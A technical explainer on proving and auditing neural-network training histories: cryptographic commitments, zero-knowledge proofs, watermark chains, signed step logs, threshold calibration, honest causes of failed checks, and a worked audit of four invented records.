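A forger who puts a history together afterwards already has the final weights and can make the earlier checkpoints fit them. A trainer who publishes a commitment to each checkpoint as it appears can't do this, because checkpoint 10 is fixed before checkpoint 200 exists. Each commitment takes only a few dozen bytes, and the checkpoints themselves can stay private.

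Committing to training records as they are produced helps most in an ownership dispute, because a thief can't commit to a model before stealing it. It helps a regulator less, because a dishonest developer can commit to false records from the start of training. But the regulator can choose which stretches to re-run after the commitments are public, when the developer can no longer repair just those stretches.

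### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

The hash of a checkpoint is typically 32 bytes long, however large the file. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so a trainer who publishes the hash can't swap the checkpoint later. But a plain hash doesn't hide a file that people can guess. If the file is a seed such as 2 or 3, anyone can hash small numbers and compare the results. A commitment scheme therefore hashes the file together with a secret random number.

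For the training data, a Merkle tree is more practical than one big hash because the trainer can reveal one batch without the rest. The trainer hashes each example, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, called the root. Publishing the root before training prevents the trainer from changing the claimed data afterwards. The trainer can later show that an example belongs to the dataset by revealing one hash per level, which for a million examples is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

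Separate hashes don't fix the order of the checkpoints or show whether one is missing. If each record also contains the hash of the record before it, removing, inserting or reordering a record breaks the next link in the chain.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a record, so the trainer can't disown it later. But someone who steals the key could sign a replacement history. In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma limit the damage by deriving a new key for every record and discarding the old one, so a stolen key can't be used to sign earlier records.

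A thief can also sign a copy of the checkpoints, but a timestamp from a public ledger, such as a blockchain, shows who had them first. The timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the record could be much older. To rule that out, the verifier can issue a nonce (a fresh random number) that the record must contain.

Together, the nonce and the timestamp limit when the trainer could have made the record. If a trainer claims a three-week run and all 200 checkpoints have timestamps from one afternoon, the verifier should ask why. Timestamps spread over three weeks are weaker evidence, since they show that the time passed but not that any computer was training during it.

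Every tool above has the same weakness. A trainer with no independent witness could publish consistent commitments to a computation that never happened, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). They propose that the auditor install a device that hashes the traffic between the machines in the data centre.

### Why a hash cannot measure distance

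With a good hash function, changing the last digit of one weight produces an unrelated hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two checkpoints are identical, but not how far apart they are, so a checkpoint that differs only by a rounding error fails the comparison just as one from a different network does.

Rounding noise alone can make an honest trainer fail verification in any scheme where the verifier re-runs some training and compares hashes. In *PoLO*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to an earlier scheme of that kind.

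The simplest solution is to use the hash only for identification. The trainer hands over the checkpoint, and the verifier hashes it to confirm it is the one the trainer committed to, then measures the re-run error as usual. The hash stops the trainer from choosing the checkpoint after learning which stretch the verifier will re-run. It doesn't help with choosing a tolerance, and the trainer has to keep the checkpoints and reveal some of them.

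Alternatively, the trainer can remove the noise with rounding logs or deterministic software, so that the hashes match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that bit-exact training slowed a 7-billion-weight Llama model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100 GPUs. The overhead is much larger when several GPUs share the work of a single layer. In that setup, deterministic settings reduced communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

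### Deriving the start and the data order from the data

Choi and colleagues go further and remove the trainer's choice of seed. The trainer hashes every training example, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number $r$, and hashes the result:

$$s = H\big(H(x_1) \,\|\, H(x_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(x_n) \,\|\, r\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining end to end. Two public random-number generators then turn the seed $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the training data. A verifier who has the hashes of the examples can recompute $s$, regenerate the weights and the order, and compare them with the record.

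Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which gives different initial weights and an unrelated data order. If a trainer later claims to have used a slightly different dataset, the checkpoints will still fit the old order and not the new one, which the memorisation test can detect. The trainer also can't design examples to suit the weights at a particular step, because those weights depend on the data order, which depends on the finished dataset.

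The verifier no longer needs a statistical test of whether the first checkpoint looks random, because only one first checkpoint is valid for a given dataset and $r$. This assumes a random number generator that produces the same numbers on every platform, which standard generators don't always do.

The number $r$ lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with different seeds. It also leaves about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from, so a cautious verifier could choose $r$ instead of the trainer. In an ownership dispute, a 32-bit number is too short to keep the starting point secret from someone who has the data, so the trainer would want a much longer one.

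Choi and colleagues argue that it may be infeasible to find a second valid start from which honest training leads to the same final weights, but they have not proved it. Their argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

The method requires the trainer to have the data before training begins, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training. If data arrive in large instalments, the trainer can derive a new seed for each one. The method doesn't prevent training on undeclared extra data. A correct first checkpoint also doesn't show that the later ones were trained from it, so the verifier still needs the distance tests and the re-runs.

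### Proving that hidden checkpoints pass the checks

Many trainers would rather not show their checkpoints to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In A2-DIDM, the statement is that the trainer knows a series of checkpoints that match the published commitments and pass the scheme's three checks, including the start-to-end test. Xie and colleagues construct the proof as follows:

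1. The trainer commits to each checkpoint, together with a public key and the checks it has to pass.
2. An inner proof shows that the commitments match the checkpoints and that the checkpoints pass.
3. An outer proof shows that the inner proof is valid, while hiding the details of the checks.
4. The trainer publishes the commitments and the outer proof on a blockchain, which adds a timestamp.

The verifier checks only the outer proof. The slowest part of this check would normally be a series of pairings, which are operations on elliptic curves. An accumulator combines them so that a single pairing at the end is enough, however long the training was.

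Xie and colleagues timed the commitment part on one processor thread, with short vectors in place of real checkpoints:

| Weights in the vector | One-off setup | Creating the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 233 s | 34 s | 0.003 s |
| 128 | 458 s | 65 s | 0.003 s |
| 256 | 913 s | 129 s | 0.003 s |

In a separate test of the whole transaction with ten records, setup took 23 minutes and proving took 15 minutes. Checking the Merkle root took 0.22 seconds. Xie and colleagues describe the proof's size as constant but don't give it in bytes. The accumulator is two points on an elliptic curve, which take about 96 bytes when compressed.

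These times were already achieved with a hash function that suits zero-knowledge proofs, which made proving about 80% faster than a more traditional choice. But the proving time still doubles when the number of weights doubles. At that rate, one checkpoint of ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, would take about two months on one thread. More processors would help, but a history has many checkpoints. The experiments with forged histories used real networks, but the timings used vectors of at most 256 weights, so nobody has yet shown the complete system working at a realistic size.

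Even a fast zero-knowledge proof would be only as strong as the checks it covers. It shows that the hidden checkpoints pass those checks, so a forged history that passes also gets a valid proof. For example, A2-DIDM's check on neighbouring checkpoints compares their lengths and not the weights themselves, and proving it in zero knowledge doesn't fix that. Secrecy arguably makes a weak check more dangerous, because nobody can inspect the checkpoints for problems the checks missed.

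Because A2-DIDM hides the details of its checks, the verifier also needs some assurance that the proof covers the agreed tests and thresholds. The start-to-end test needs fresh random starts for comparison, and the trainer shouldn't pick them.

### Proving the training itself

A stronger kind of proof shows that each set of weights is the result of applying the stated update to the previous set, using the committed data. The arithmetic inside the proof is exact, so no tolerance is needed. A history made without training can't pass, even if the distances between its checkpoints are plausible.

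Such proofs exist for small networks and for small pieces of larger ones. According to Liu and Sharma, zkDL, published in 2025, needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. At that speed, the 78,000 steps of the image classifiers in Proof-of-Learning would take less than 22 hours to prove. Deng and colleagues report that a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. At that speed, 78,000 steps would take more than two years. The two figures come from different set-ups, so they don't reliably show which system is better.

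For language models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days to prove. They also cite an estimate that proving full pretraining with existing methods would multiply the cost of training a frontier model by about 500,000.

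Arithmetic is another obstacle, because proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, while GPUs train in floating point. The model must first be converted to fixed-point numbers, which round differently, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. After thousands of steps, the results could be far apart. To get a proof of the actual model, the trainer would have to train it in the proof system's arithmetic.

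Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would avoid both obstacles by proving only randomly chosen steps, in the GPU's own number format. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, architecture and starting weights. At every step, it also commits to hashes of intermediate results. When the auditor picks a step, the trainer recomputes it on a GPU and proves that a random sample of the results is correct.

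They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the cost of the proofs. The trainer would also need about 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the last 100 steps. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many leading developers now rely on.

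### Watermarks that depend on earlier checkpoints

PoLO does without both re-runs and zero-knowledge proofs. It uses watermarks, which are strings of bits that a trainer hides in selected weights by adding a term to the loss. A normal watermark marks only the finished model. In PoLO, the trainer embeds a new one in each part of the training (a "shard") and derives it from the hash

$$h_x = H(W_{x-1},\, x,\, \mu,\, \text{id})$$

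where $W_{x-1}$ is the last checkpoint of the previous shard, $\mu$ is a secret nonce from the verifier, and id identifies the trainer. A shard ends when at least 99% of the watermark's bits are readable, which took between one and about three epochs on average in the experiments.

To check a shard, the verifier asks for the checkpoints at its beginning and end. It computes the expected watermark from the first checkpoint, reads the watermark in the second, and compares the bits. It also measures the second checkpoint's accuracy on public test data. Hardware noise doesn't affect the check, because the verifier hashes an exact copy of the first checkpoint and never repeats any training. The trainer doesn't have to reveal any training data.

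Deng and colleagues tested PoLO on eight combinations of network and dataset. Here are four of them, with 512-bit watermarks and every shard checked:

| Network and data | Training alone | Training with PoLO | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 963 s | 993 s | 194 s |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 8,403 s | 8,438 s | 495 s |
| VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 25,419 s | 25,443 s | 445 s |
| MiniBERT, AG News (text) | 2,452 s | 2,487 s | 82 s |

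Watermarking added at most about 3% to the training time. Deng and colleagues report that verification took less than 13% of the training time for every network, but it took nearly 20% for AlexNet according to their figures. They compare PoLO with a version of Proof-of-Learning in which the verifier repeats almost the whole training run. This comparison favors PoLO, since a verifier would normally re-run only selected stretches.

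They also report that forging a PoLO record takes 1.1 to 4 times as much computation as making one honestly. That range roughly fits only one of the two kinds of forgery they tested. The other took less than 6% of the honest time, but the forged model's accuracy was 12 to 50 percentage points below the honest model's. The scheme therefore needs the accuracy check, and the verifier has to set a demanding threshold.

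The chain of watermarks is good evidence of the order of the checkpoints, because no one can work out a shard's watermark without the previous checkpoint and the nonce, and changing an early checkpoint changes the watermark that should follow it. But the watermarks contain no information about which data the trainer used or whether the updates followed the claimed settings. The verification procedure also doesn't test whether the starting weights are random, so further training of an existing model could look the same as training from scratch unless the verifier separately checks the first checkpoint.

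### A signed record of every step

Training Witnesses, published in September 2026, records every update as it happens. A program on the trainer's own machine adds an entry to a signed chain at each step:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch.
2. The trainer runs the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. A random number computed from the entries so far decides whether to check the step. The trainer can't predict it before committing to the result.
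4. If the step is due for a check, the program repeats it and compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimiser state, and one randomly chosen weight.

The fingerprint of the weights is a projection, made by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix to get a much smaller one. A change that leaves the projection the same has to alter many weights at once, so a random check of a single weight is more likely to find it. Similar weights have similar projections, so comparing the projections directly can work despite small rounding differences. However, the published algorithm hashes the projection, which again allows only exact comparison.

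Liu and Sharma prove that an honest record always passes. For a record with $k$ false updates, they prove a limit on the chance of acceptance:

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le \left(1 - \frac{p\,g}{d}\right)^k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of checking a step, $d$ is the number of weights, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that a change can alter without affecting the projection. (The formula leaves out the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography.)

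For a large model this guarantee is very weak. Suppose that $p$ is 1%, $d$ is 100 million and $g$ is 1,000 (an invented figure). The limit then falls to 5% only after about 30 million false updates, far more than the number of steps in most runs. The guarantee is stronger for false updates that a check is certain to expose. The chance of missing all $k$ of them is $(1-p)^k$, which is 99% for one false update and 5% for 300.

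The experiments spread the false data evenly over the run, which is the more favourable case for random checks. With 1% of the steps checked, the system detected added, missing and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. For a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more GPU memory.

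The verifier can check the record in a single pass on one processor core, using a constant amount of memory. The record and the time needed to read it both grow with the length of the run. Much of the record consists of fingerprints of the data, one for every short window of text.

Those fingerprints let a verifier look up whether a particular text was in the training data. The lookup can confirm that a text was absent, which the memorisation test can't do and which a regulator would want for texts on cyber-exploits. It finds only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase.

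All of this depends on the recording program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. The formal guarantee assumes the program's output comes with a secure cryptographic proof. To save time, the working system uses an obfuscated program instead, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That is a much stronger assumption than trusting a hash function, particularly if the trainer is a well-funded company or a government.

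The method also leaves checking the starting weights to the verifier, who needs a full copy of them and of the optimiser's initial state. The record contains a hash of both, so the trainer can't change them later. Liu and Sharma deliberately make no claim about where they came from, because the system should work for fine-tuning as well as for training from scratch. A valid record could therefore begin with someone else's trained model, or with a model that had already learned the text the verifier is looking for. In the second case, the lookup would correctly show that the text was absent from the recorded run. If the trainer claims to have started from scratch, the verifier can rule out both cases by requiring starting weights derived from the data, as in the scheme by Choi and colleagues, and regenerating them. For a fine-tuned model, the verifier also needs a record of the earlier training.

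## Setting the thresholds and reaching a verdict

Nearly every check on a checkpoint history ends by comparing a number with a threshold, and a badly chosen threshold can ruin a good check. Jia and colleagues want the verifier to calibrate the tolerance before verification starts, because the right value depends on the hardware, the architecture, the data, the checkpoint interval and the training settings. They add that the law could set acceptable ranges. Either way, the verifier should fix the thresholds before looking at the record, because afterwards it's too easy to move one, even unintentionally, until the check gives the expected result.

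### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a verifier rejects an honest record, and a miss occurs when it accepts a forged one. A stricter threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses. A verifier can estimate the false alarm rate by training models honestly and counting how many fail the check. But a miss rate applies only to the kinds of forgery tested, so a check that caught every forgery in an experiment may still miss a new kind.

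Even the false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from a small experiment. If none of $n$ honest runs fails the test, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Twenty runs without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 15%, and it takes 300 to show that it is below 1%.

Checking many stretches of one record raises the rate further. Su and colleagues give a formula for this. If a history has $K$ stretches, of which $R$ would fail through bad luck, and the verifier picks $q$ of them at random, the chance of a false alarm is

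$$1 - \binom{K-R}{q} \Big/ \binom{K}{q}$$

With 500 stretches, 2 unlucky ones and 25 picks, that is 9.8%, although only 0.4% of the stretches would fail.

The probability that a flagged record is forged also depends on how common forgery is. Suppose 1 record in 100 is forged, and a check has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 records, it flags 90 of the 100 forged ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged records are forged. In an ownership dispute, a flagged record is much more likely to be forged, because two parties who both claim to have trained the same weights can't both be right.

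For these reasons it makes sense to have three verdicts instead of two:

- **Consistent:** the record passed every check.
- **Unexplained:** it failed a check, but an honest cause that the verifier hasn't yet tested could account for the failure.
- **Contradicted:** it failed a check and no honest cause fits, so at least one claim in the record is false.

A contradicted record may still come from an honest trainer who saved the wrong file.

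### Calibrating on honest runs

The most direct way to set a threshold is to train several reference models with the claimed settings and different seeds, then measure the values that honest training produces. A history with 50 layers and 200 stretches gives 10,000 comparisons. If each comparison had a 1% false alarm rate, an honest history would fail about 100 of them. The Bonferroni correction would lower the rate for each comparison to one in a million to keep the rate for the whole history at 1%, but nobody can train enough reference models to find the threshold that honest values cross only once in a million comparisons.

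It is easier to reduce each run to a single number. Let $x_{\ell,i}$ be the measurement for layer $\ell$ in stretch $i$, and let $c_{\ell,i}$ be its typical honest value, taken from a separate set of runs. The run's score is its worst result anywhere:

$$M = \max_{\ell,\,i} \frac{x_{\ell,i}}{c_{\ell,i}}$$

Dividing by $c_{\ell,i}$ gives every layer and every phase of training its own threshold. If the submitted run is honest and otherwise like the $n$ reference runs, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The submitted run therefore scores highest with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 5% for 19 reference runs and 1% for 99. No further correction for the number of comparisons is necessary, even if the layers are related. The same rule applies to the shuffled copies that Zhu and colleagues use, and the quantile that Seddik and colleagues take from honest runs is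 closely related.

With a single reference run, the rule gives a false alarm rate of one half, so schemes with little calibration data add a safety margin. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the largest honest re-run error by ten, and Su and colleagues triple theirs. These margins are reasonable guesses, but their false alarm rates are unknown.

The runs that set a threshold can't also test it fairly. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which describes a way to verify privacy-preserving training on older GPUs, calibrates on 32 honest runs, fixes the parameters, and only then estimates false alarms on a new run with a fresh seed. But one new run is too few to show how much runs differ.

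Reference runs also have to match the submitted run in the right respects, such as the number of training steps. Nguyen and colleagues' verifier has less data than the trainer, so it needs more epochs (passes through its data) to take the same number of steps. When they matched the number of epochs instead, one of their checks rejected 8.9% of honest runs with the fully connected network, up from none, and 4.4% of those with the convolutional network.

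For a large model, even one reference run may take too much compute. The verifier can then calibrate only the re-run error, by repeating the same stretch of training on two or more kinds of GPU and comparing the results. This measures the hardware noise at the point where the verifier needs to know it.

Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that such case-by-case thresholds help. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) studied records of AI workflows, which a challenger checks by repeating a stage five times and comparing the results with the recorded one. Of 29 false records that were very close to the truth, a fixed threshold caught 2, while one set separately for each case caught 19. Neither rejected an honest record. Even the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight, caught only 9. Repeating the stage more often could not make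 up for a badly chosen threshold.

Even for a noisy stretch, the tolerance should have a limit. Nguyen and colleagues divide the re-run error by the distance that the weights moved in the re-run, so a value of 1 means that the error is as large as the whole movement. On their convolutional network, calibration gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. One forged run passed because the verifier happened to pick a stretch in which only 35 of the 50 steps had been run, and its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. If calibration gives a tolerance that high, the verifier should use shorter stretches or conclude that the re-run can't show whether the history was forged.

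### Why one tolerance cannot serve a whole run

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much the noise depends on the phase of training. They trained a language model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps. They then copied each checkpoint and added a random perturbation to the copy's weights, with a norm one hundred-thousandth that of the weights. They continued training the original and the copy on the same batches.

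They compared the two by subtracting one's latest update from the other's and dividing the length of the difference by the length of the original's update. This relative update distance is 0 if the updates are identical and about 1.41 if they have the same length but unrelated directions. They also compared the weights this way.

| | From step 2000 | From step 4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update distance after 200 steps | 0.960 | 0.039 |
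| Relative weight distance after 1,000 steps | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| Relative update distance with a different batch order | about 1.43 | about 1.43 |

The same disturbance had about 25 times as much effect on the updates from one checkpoint as from the other, but the weight distances matter more for setting a tolerance. Over 1,000 steps, a tolerance of 0.015 would suit step 4000 but reject an honest re-run from step 2000 if its noise grew as the disturbance did. A tolerance of 0.4 would let that re-run pass, but it would also accept errors at step 4000 more than 25 times as large as those the disturbance caused there.

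Making the disturbance ten times smaller barely changed the final weight distance, so slightly better hardware would probably not solve the problem. Validation loss doesn't help either, because it differed by at most 0.06 between the two versions, even when they had drifted far apart.

The last row of the table suggests where a re-run is most informative. From step 4000, training on the wrong batches changed the updates about 37 times as much as the disturbance did. From step 2000, it changed them only 1.5 times as much, which leaves little room to set a threshold between the two effects. The verifier needs to re-run shorter stretches there, and a trainer who expects an audit should save checkpoints more often in that part of the run.

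The learning rate roughly indicates which parts those are. Across ten checkpoints of this run, it had a correlation of 0.984 with the final update distance, compared with 0.640 for Liu, Xie and colleagues' own sensitivity score. Under the published schedule, the rate at step 2000 was nearly four times the rate at step 4000. But the rate doesn't determine everything. In two further runs with other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1500 and 3500, with update distances of 0.957 and 0.236, while the stable checkpoints had distances of 0.021 and 0.022.

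Some runs vary less. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, using a newer optimiser called Muon for most of the weights. The update distance stayed between 0.058 and 0.086 at all three checkpoints they tested, although the average weight distance fell sixfold from the first to the last.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern in other networks. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, but this effect shrank quickly as training went on. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start, made runs more stable. However, more pretraining made some language models less stable when they were trained further. A verifier therefore can't assume that noise is always lowest late in a run, and has to measure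 it in each phase.

### Honest records that fail

Several ordinary training practices depart from the equations and can make an honest history fail a check. If the trainer claims to have used one, the verifier can test the claim, because each practice has consequences that the verifier can compute.

**Learning-rate restarts.** *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that grows from three layers to six and then nine. The learning rate warms up again each time the model grows, so weights that had been changing more slowly start to change faster. The weights don't jump at a restart, and the gaps between checkpoints should still fit the limits for the new rates. Because this model also gains layers, the verifier can compare only the layers that both checkpoints contain. The new layers should pass the tests for a random start.

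**Optimiser resets.** The same recipe clears Adam's running averages at each stage. Other trainers clear the averages regularly because they store them at low precision. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) explains that such averages can get stuck when each change is too small to survive rounding, and that a reset makes them responsive again. A re-run that keeps the old averages after a reset will fail, but one that starts them at zero should succeed. The first step after a reset is also distinctive, because Adam with fresh averages moves almost every weight by exactly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, a million weights therefore move a distance of $\eta\sqrt{d} = 0.3$.

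**Rollbacks and skipped batches.** *K2-V2* (2025) describes training software that returned to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss rose sharply and stayed high. After such a rollback, the next checkpoint lies closer to an older one than to its immediate predecessor. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a milder remedy, in which the software skips the update that caused the trouble and mixes its data into later batches. If the trainer forgot to log the skip, a re-run will be off by roughly one update, and the error should fall to the noise level once the verifier leaves out the skipped batch.

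**Averaged or merged weights.** The released base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, which were 25 steps apart. No training step produces this average, so re-running the last stretch of training won't reproduce it. If the trainer didn't record the proportions, the verifier can solve for them. There are only six unknowns and one equation for every weight, so a near-perfect fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Averages can also occur in the middle of a run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends resuming from an average of earlier checkpoints after a severe loss spike. An average can't be further from any of the checkpoints in it than the two most distant ones are from each other, so averaging can't explain a jump to unrelated weights.

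**Reduced precision.** Trainers often save checkpoints in a 16-bit format even if they trained in 32 bits. For a million Gaussian weights with $\sigma = 0.05$, rounding moves the checkpoint by about 0.01 in float16 and 0.08 in bfloat16, which can be far more than the noise in a re-run. Rounding is easy to confirm, because every weight in the file will fit exactly into the 16-bit format. Low precision can also make training appear to stop. In K2-V2, the length of the weight vector stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015, and the developers suspect a precision limit. Nearly identical checkpoints at the end of a run may therefore not be copies.

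**Missing checkpoints.** A checkpoint may be missing because a disk failed or someone deleted the file. The distance between the checkpoints on either side of the gap should be within the limit for the combined interval, and the step numbers should show which checkpoint is absent. If the trainer published a commitment to the missing file, the verifier can re-run training across the gap and ask whether another copy exists. If the combined interval is too long to re-run reliably, that part of the record remains unverified.

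### Neurons in a different order

The most confusing honest cause is a change in the order of the neurons, because it makes identical networks look unrelated. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons:

$$y = 5\max(0,\, 2x) + 1\max(0,\, -3x)$$

Its weights, with the two incoming ones first, are $(2, -3, 5, 1)$. Swapping the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the vector to $(-3, 2, 1, 5)$, but the network still computes the same function. Both versions give 10 for $x = 1$ and 3 for $x = -1$. The distance between the vectors is $\sqrt{82} \approx 9.1$, which is more than the length of either one (6.2).

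The same thing works for a layer of any size. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, $\sigma$ is the activation function (applied to each neuron separately) and $b_1$ contains the biases, then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 x + P b_1)$$

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives the general rule for networks with many layers. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that the channels of convolutional networks and the attention heads of transformers have similar symmetries.

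Ordinary training never reorders neurons, so any reordering must have another cause. It might come from converting the model to another file format or from a merging tool. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), for example, presents methods that reorder one network's neurons to line them up with another's before merging.

Those methods also let the verifier undo the change, and they took only seconds to minutes for large ResNets. The verifier pairs up similar neurons, much as Zhu and colleagues do, reorders the second checkpoint to match, and measures the distance again. According to *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022), its version of this procedure almost surely matches a network perfectly with a shuffled copy of itself. The paper's version first removes a related ambiguity, since with the activation function $\max(0, \cdot)$, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves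 the network's function unchanged.

Matching also brings unrelated networks slightly closer together, because it aligns whatever similarities exist. The verifier should therefore compare the distance after matching with the matched distance between two unrelated networks. A conversion should also appear as a jump at one identifiable point, with normal gaps before and after it.

### The order of checks

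The verifier can save a lot of computation by starting with the cheapest checks:

1. **Files.** Compare the hashes with any commitments, check the step numbers and timestamps, and confirm that the last checkpoint is the disputed model. Each stretch must also start from the checkpoint where the one before it ended. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck as described omits this, so a trainer could have one run checked and submit the model from another.
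2. **First checkpoint.** Regenerate it from a committed seed, or test whether it looks like a random draw.
3. **Weight distances.** Run the start-to-end test and compare each gap with the limit from the claimed settings. If a distance fails, match the neurons and measure again.
4. **Performance.** Measure the loss and accuracy of the checkpoints on test data.
5. **Memorisation.** Test whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data claimed for the interval before it. This takes about 1% as much computation as the training.
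6. **Re-runs.** Repeat the largest updates and some randomly chosen stretches.
7. **Full repetition.** Repeat the entire run or train several reference models. Each of these costs at least as much as the original training.

The early thresholds can be set without reference models. A contradiction at an early stage makes the later stages unnecessary, but a history that passes the early stages still needs the re-runs, because distances can't show whether the claimed batches produced the updates.

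The number of random re-runs depends on how much false training the verifier is willing to miss. If a share $s$ of the stretches is false, and every false stretch fails when re-run, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a record passes $k$ random re-runs with probability at most $(1-s)^k$. To catch 95% of the records in which a tenth of the stretches are false, the verifier needs 29 re-runs. With the 10 re-runs they used, up to 35% of such records should pass, which roughly matches their results.

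### An audit of four records

Suppose four trainers each submit a record for a different network with 1,000,000 weights. All four claim that they started from Gaussian weights with $\sigma = 0.05$ and ran 10,000 steps of plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, gradients clipped to length 1 and a weight decay of 0.0007. Each record contains 101 checkpoints, 100 steps apart.

The verifier can compute its thresholds from these settings. About half of each starting weight should remain in the final weights, since $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.5$. Fresh random starts lie about 71.6 from the final weights, so the start-to-end test sets the limit for a genuine start five standard deviations lower, at 71.4. In the verifier's own reference runs, the real starts were all between 50 and 53 from the final weights. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the weights can move at most 10.4, with 10 from the gradients and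 0.4 from the decay.

The verifier picks 25 stretches at random to re-run. Because it never picks the same stretch twice, this is enough to catch 95% of records in which 10 of 100 stretches are false. It measures the tolerance separately for each phase, so the table gives the largest error as a multiple of the tolerance for that phase. All the numbers are invented.

| Check | Record A | Record B | Record C | Record D |
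|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint: lowest corrected p-value (at least 0.01) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Start-to-end distance (at most 71.4) | 51.2 | **71.6** | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Largest gaps between neighbours (at most 10.4) | 2.4, 2.3 | 2.6, 2.5 | **71.5, 71.3** | 2.5, 2.4 |
| Verdict from the distances | Consistent | Contradicted | Unexplained | Consistent |
| Largest gap after matching neurons | not needed | not needed | **68.0** | not needed |
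| Largest re-run error (at most 1) | 0.4 | not needed | **3,500** | **60** |
| Final verdict | Consistent | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |

Record A is the honest one. Every result is within its limit, and the largest re-run error is well below the tolerance.

Record B's first checkpoint is a valid random draw, but it is no closer to the final weights than an independent draw would be. Reordered neurons can't explain this, because they would have caused a jump somewhere in the record, and there is none. Much stronger weight decay could have removed the influence of the starting weights, but then the claimed settings would be false. The claimed start and the claimed settings can't both be right, so the verifier can reject the record without repeating any training.

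The middle of record C comes from another run. The start and end come from the same run, so the start-to-end test passes, but the history jumps away from that run and later jumps back. The verdict is at first "unexplained", because someone might have converted the model to another format and later converted it back. That would produce two jumps of the same size, but matching the neurons would then reduce the gaps to about 2. Here, matching reduces the larger gap only to 68.0, about the same as for two unrelated reference models. Re-running the two stretches confirms the result, since 100 steps of the claimed training end far from the recorded checkpoints.

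Record D passes every distance check but fails the re-runs on all 25 random stretches, with errors of 40 to 60 times the tolerance. Before deciding, the verifier considers honest causes. Plain SGD keeps no running averages that the trainer could have reset. The files contain full 32-bit weights, so rounding on saving doesn't explain the errors, and a few skipped batches would affect only a few stretches. The claimed batches and settings therefore did not produce these checkpoints.

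A trainer whose software logged the wrong batch order would get the same result as record D. The trainer could submit a corrected log, and the verifier should then re-run newly chosen random stretches. If the corrected record passes, the first one was still false, but probably because of a mistake.
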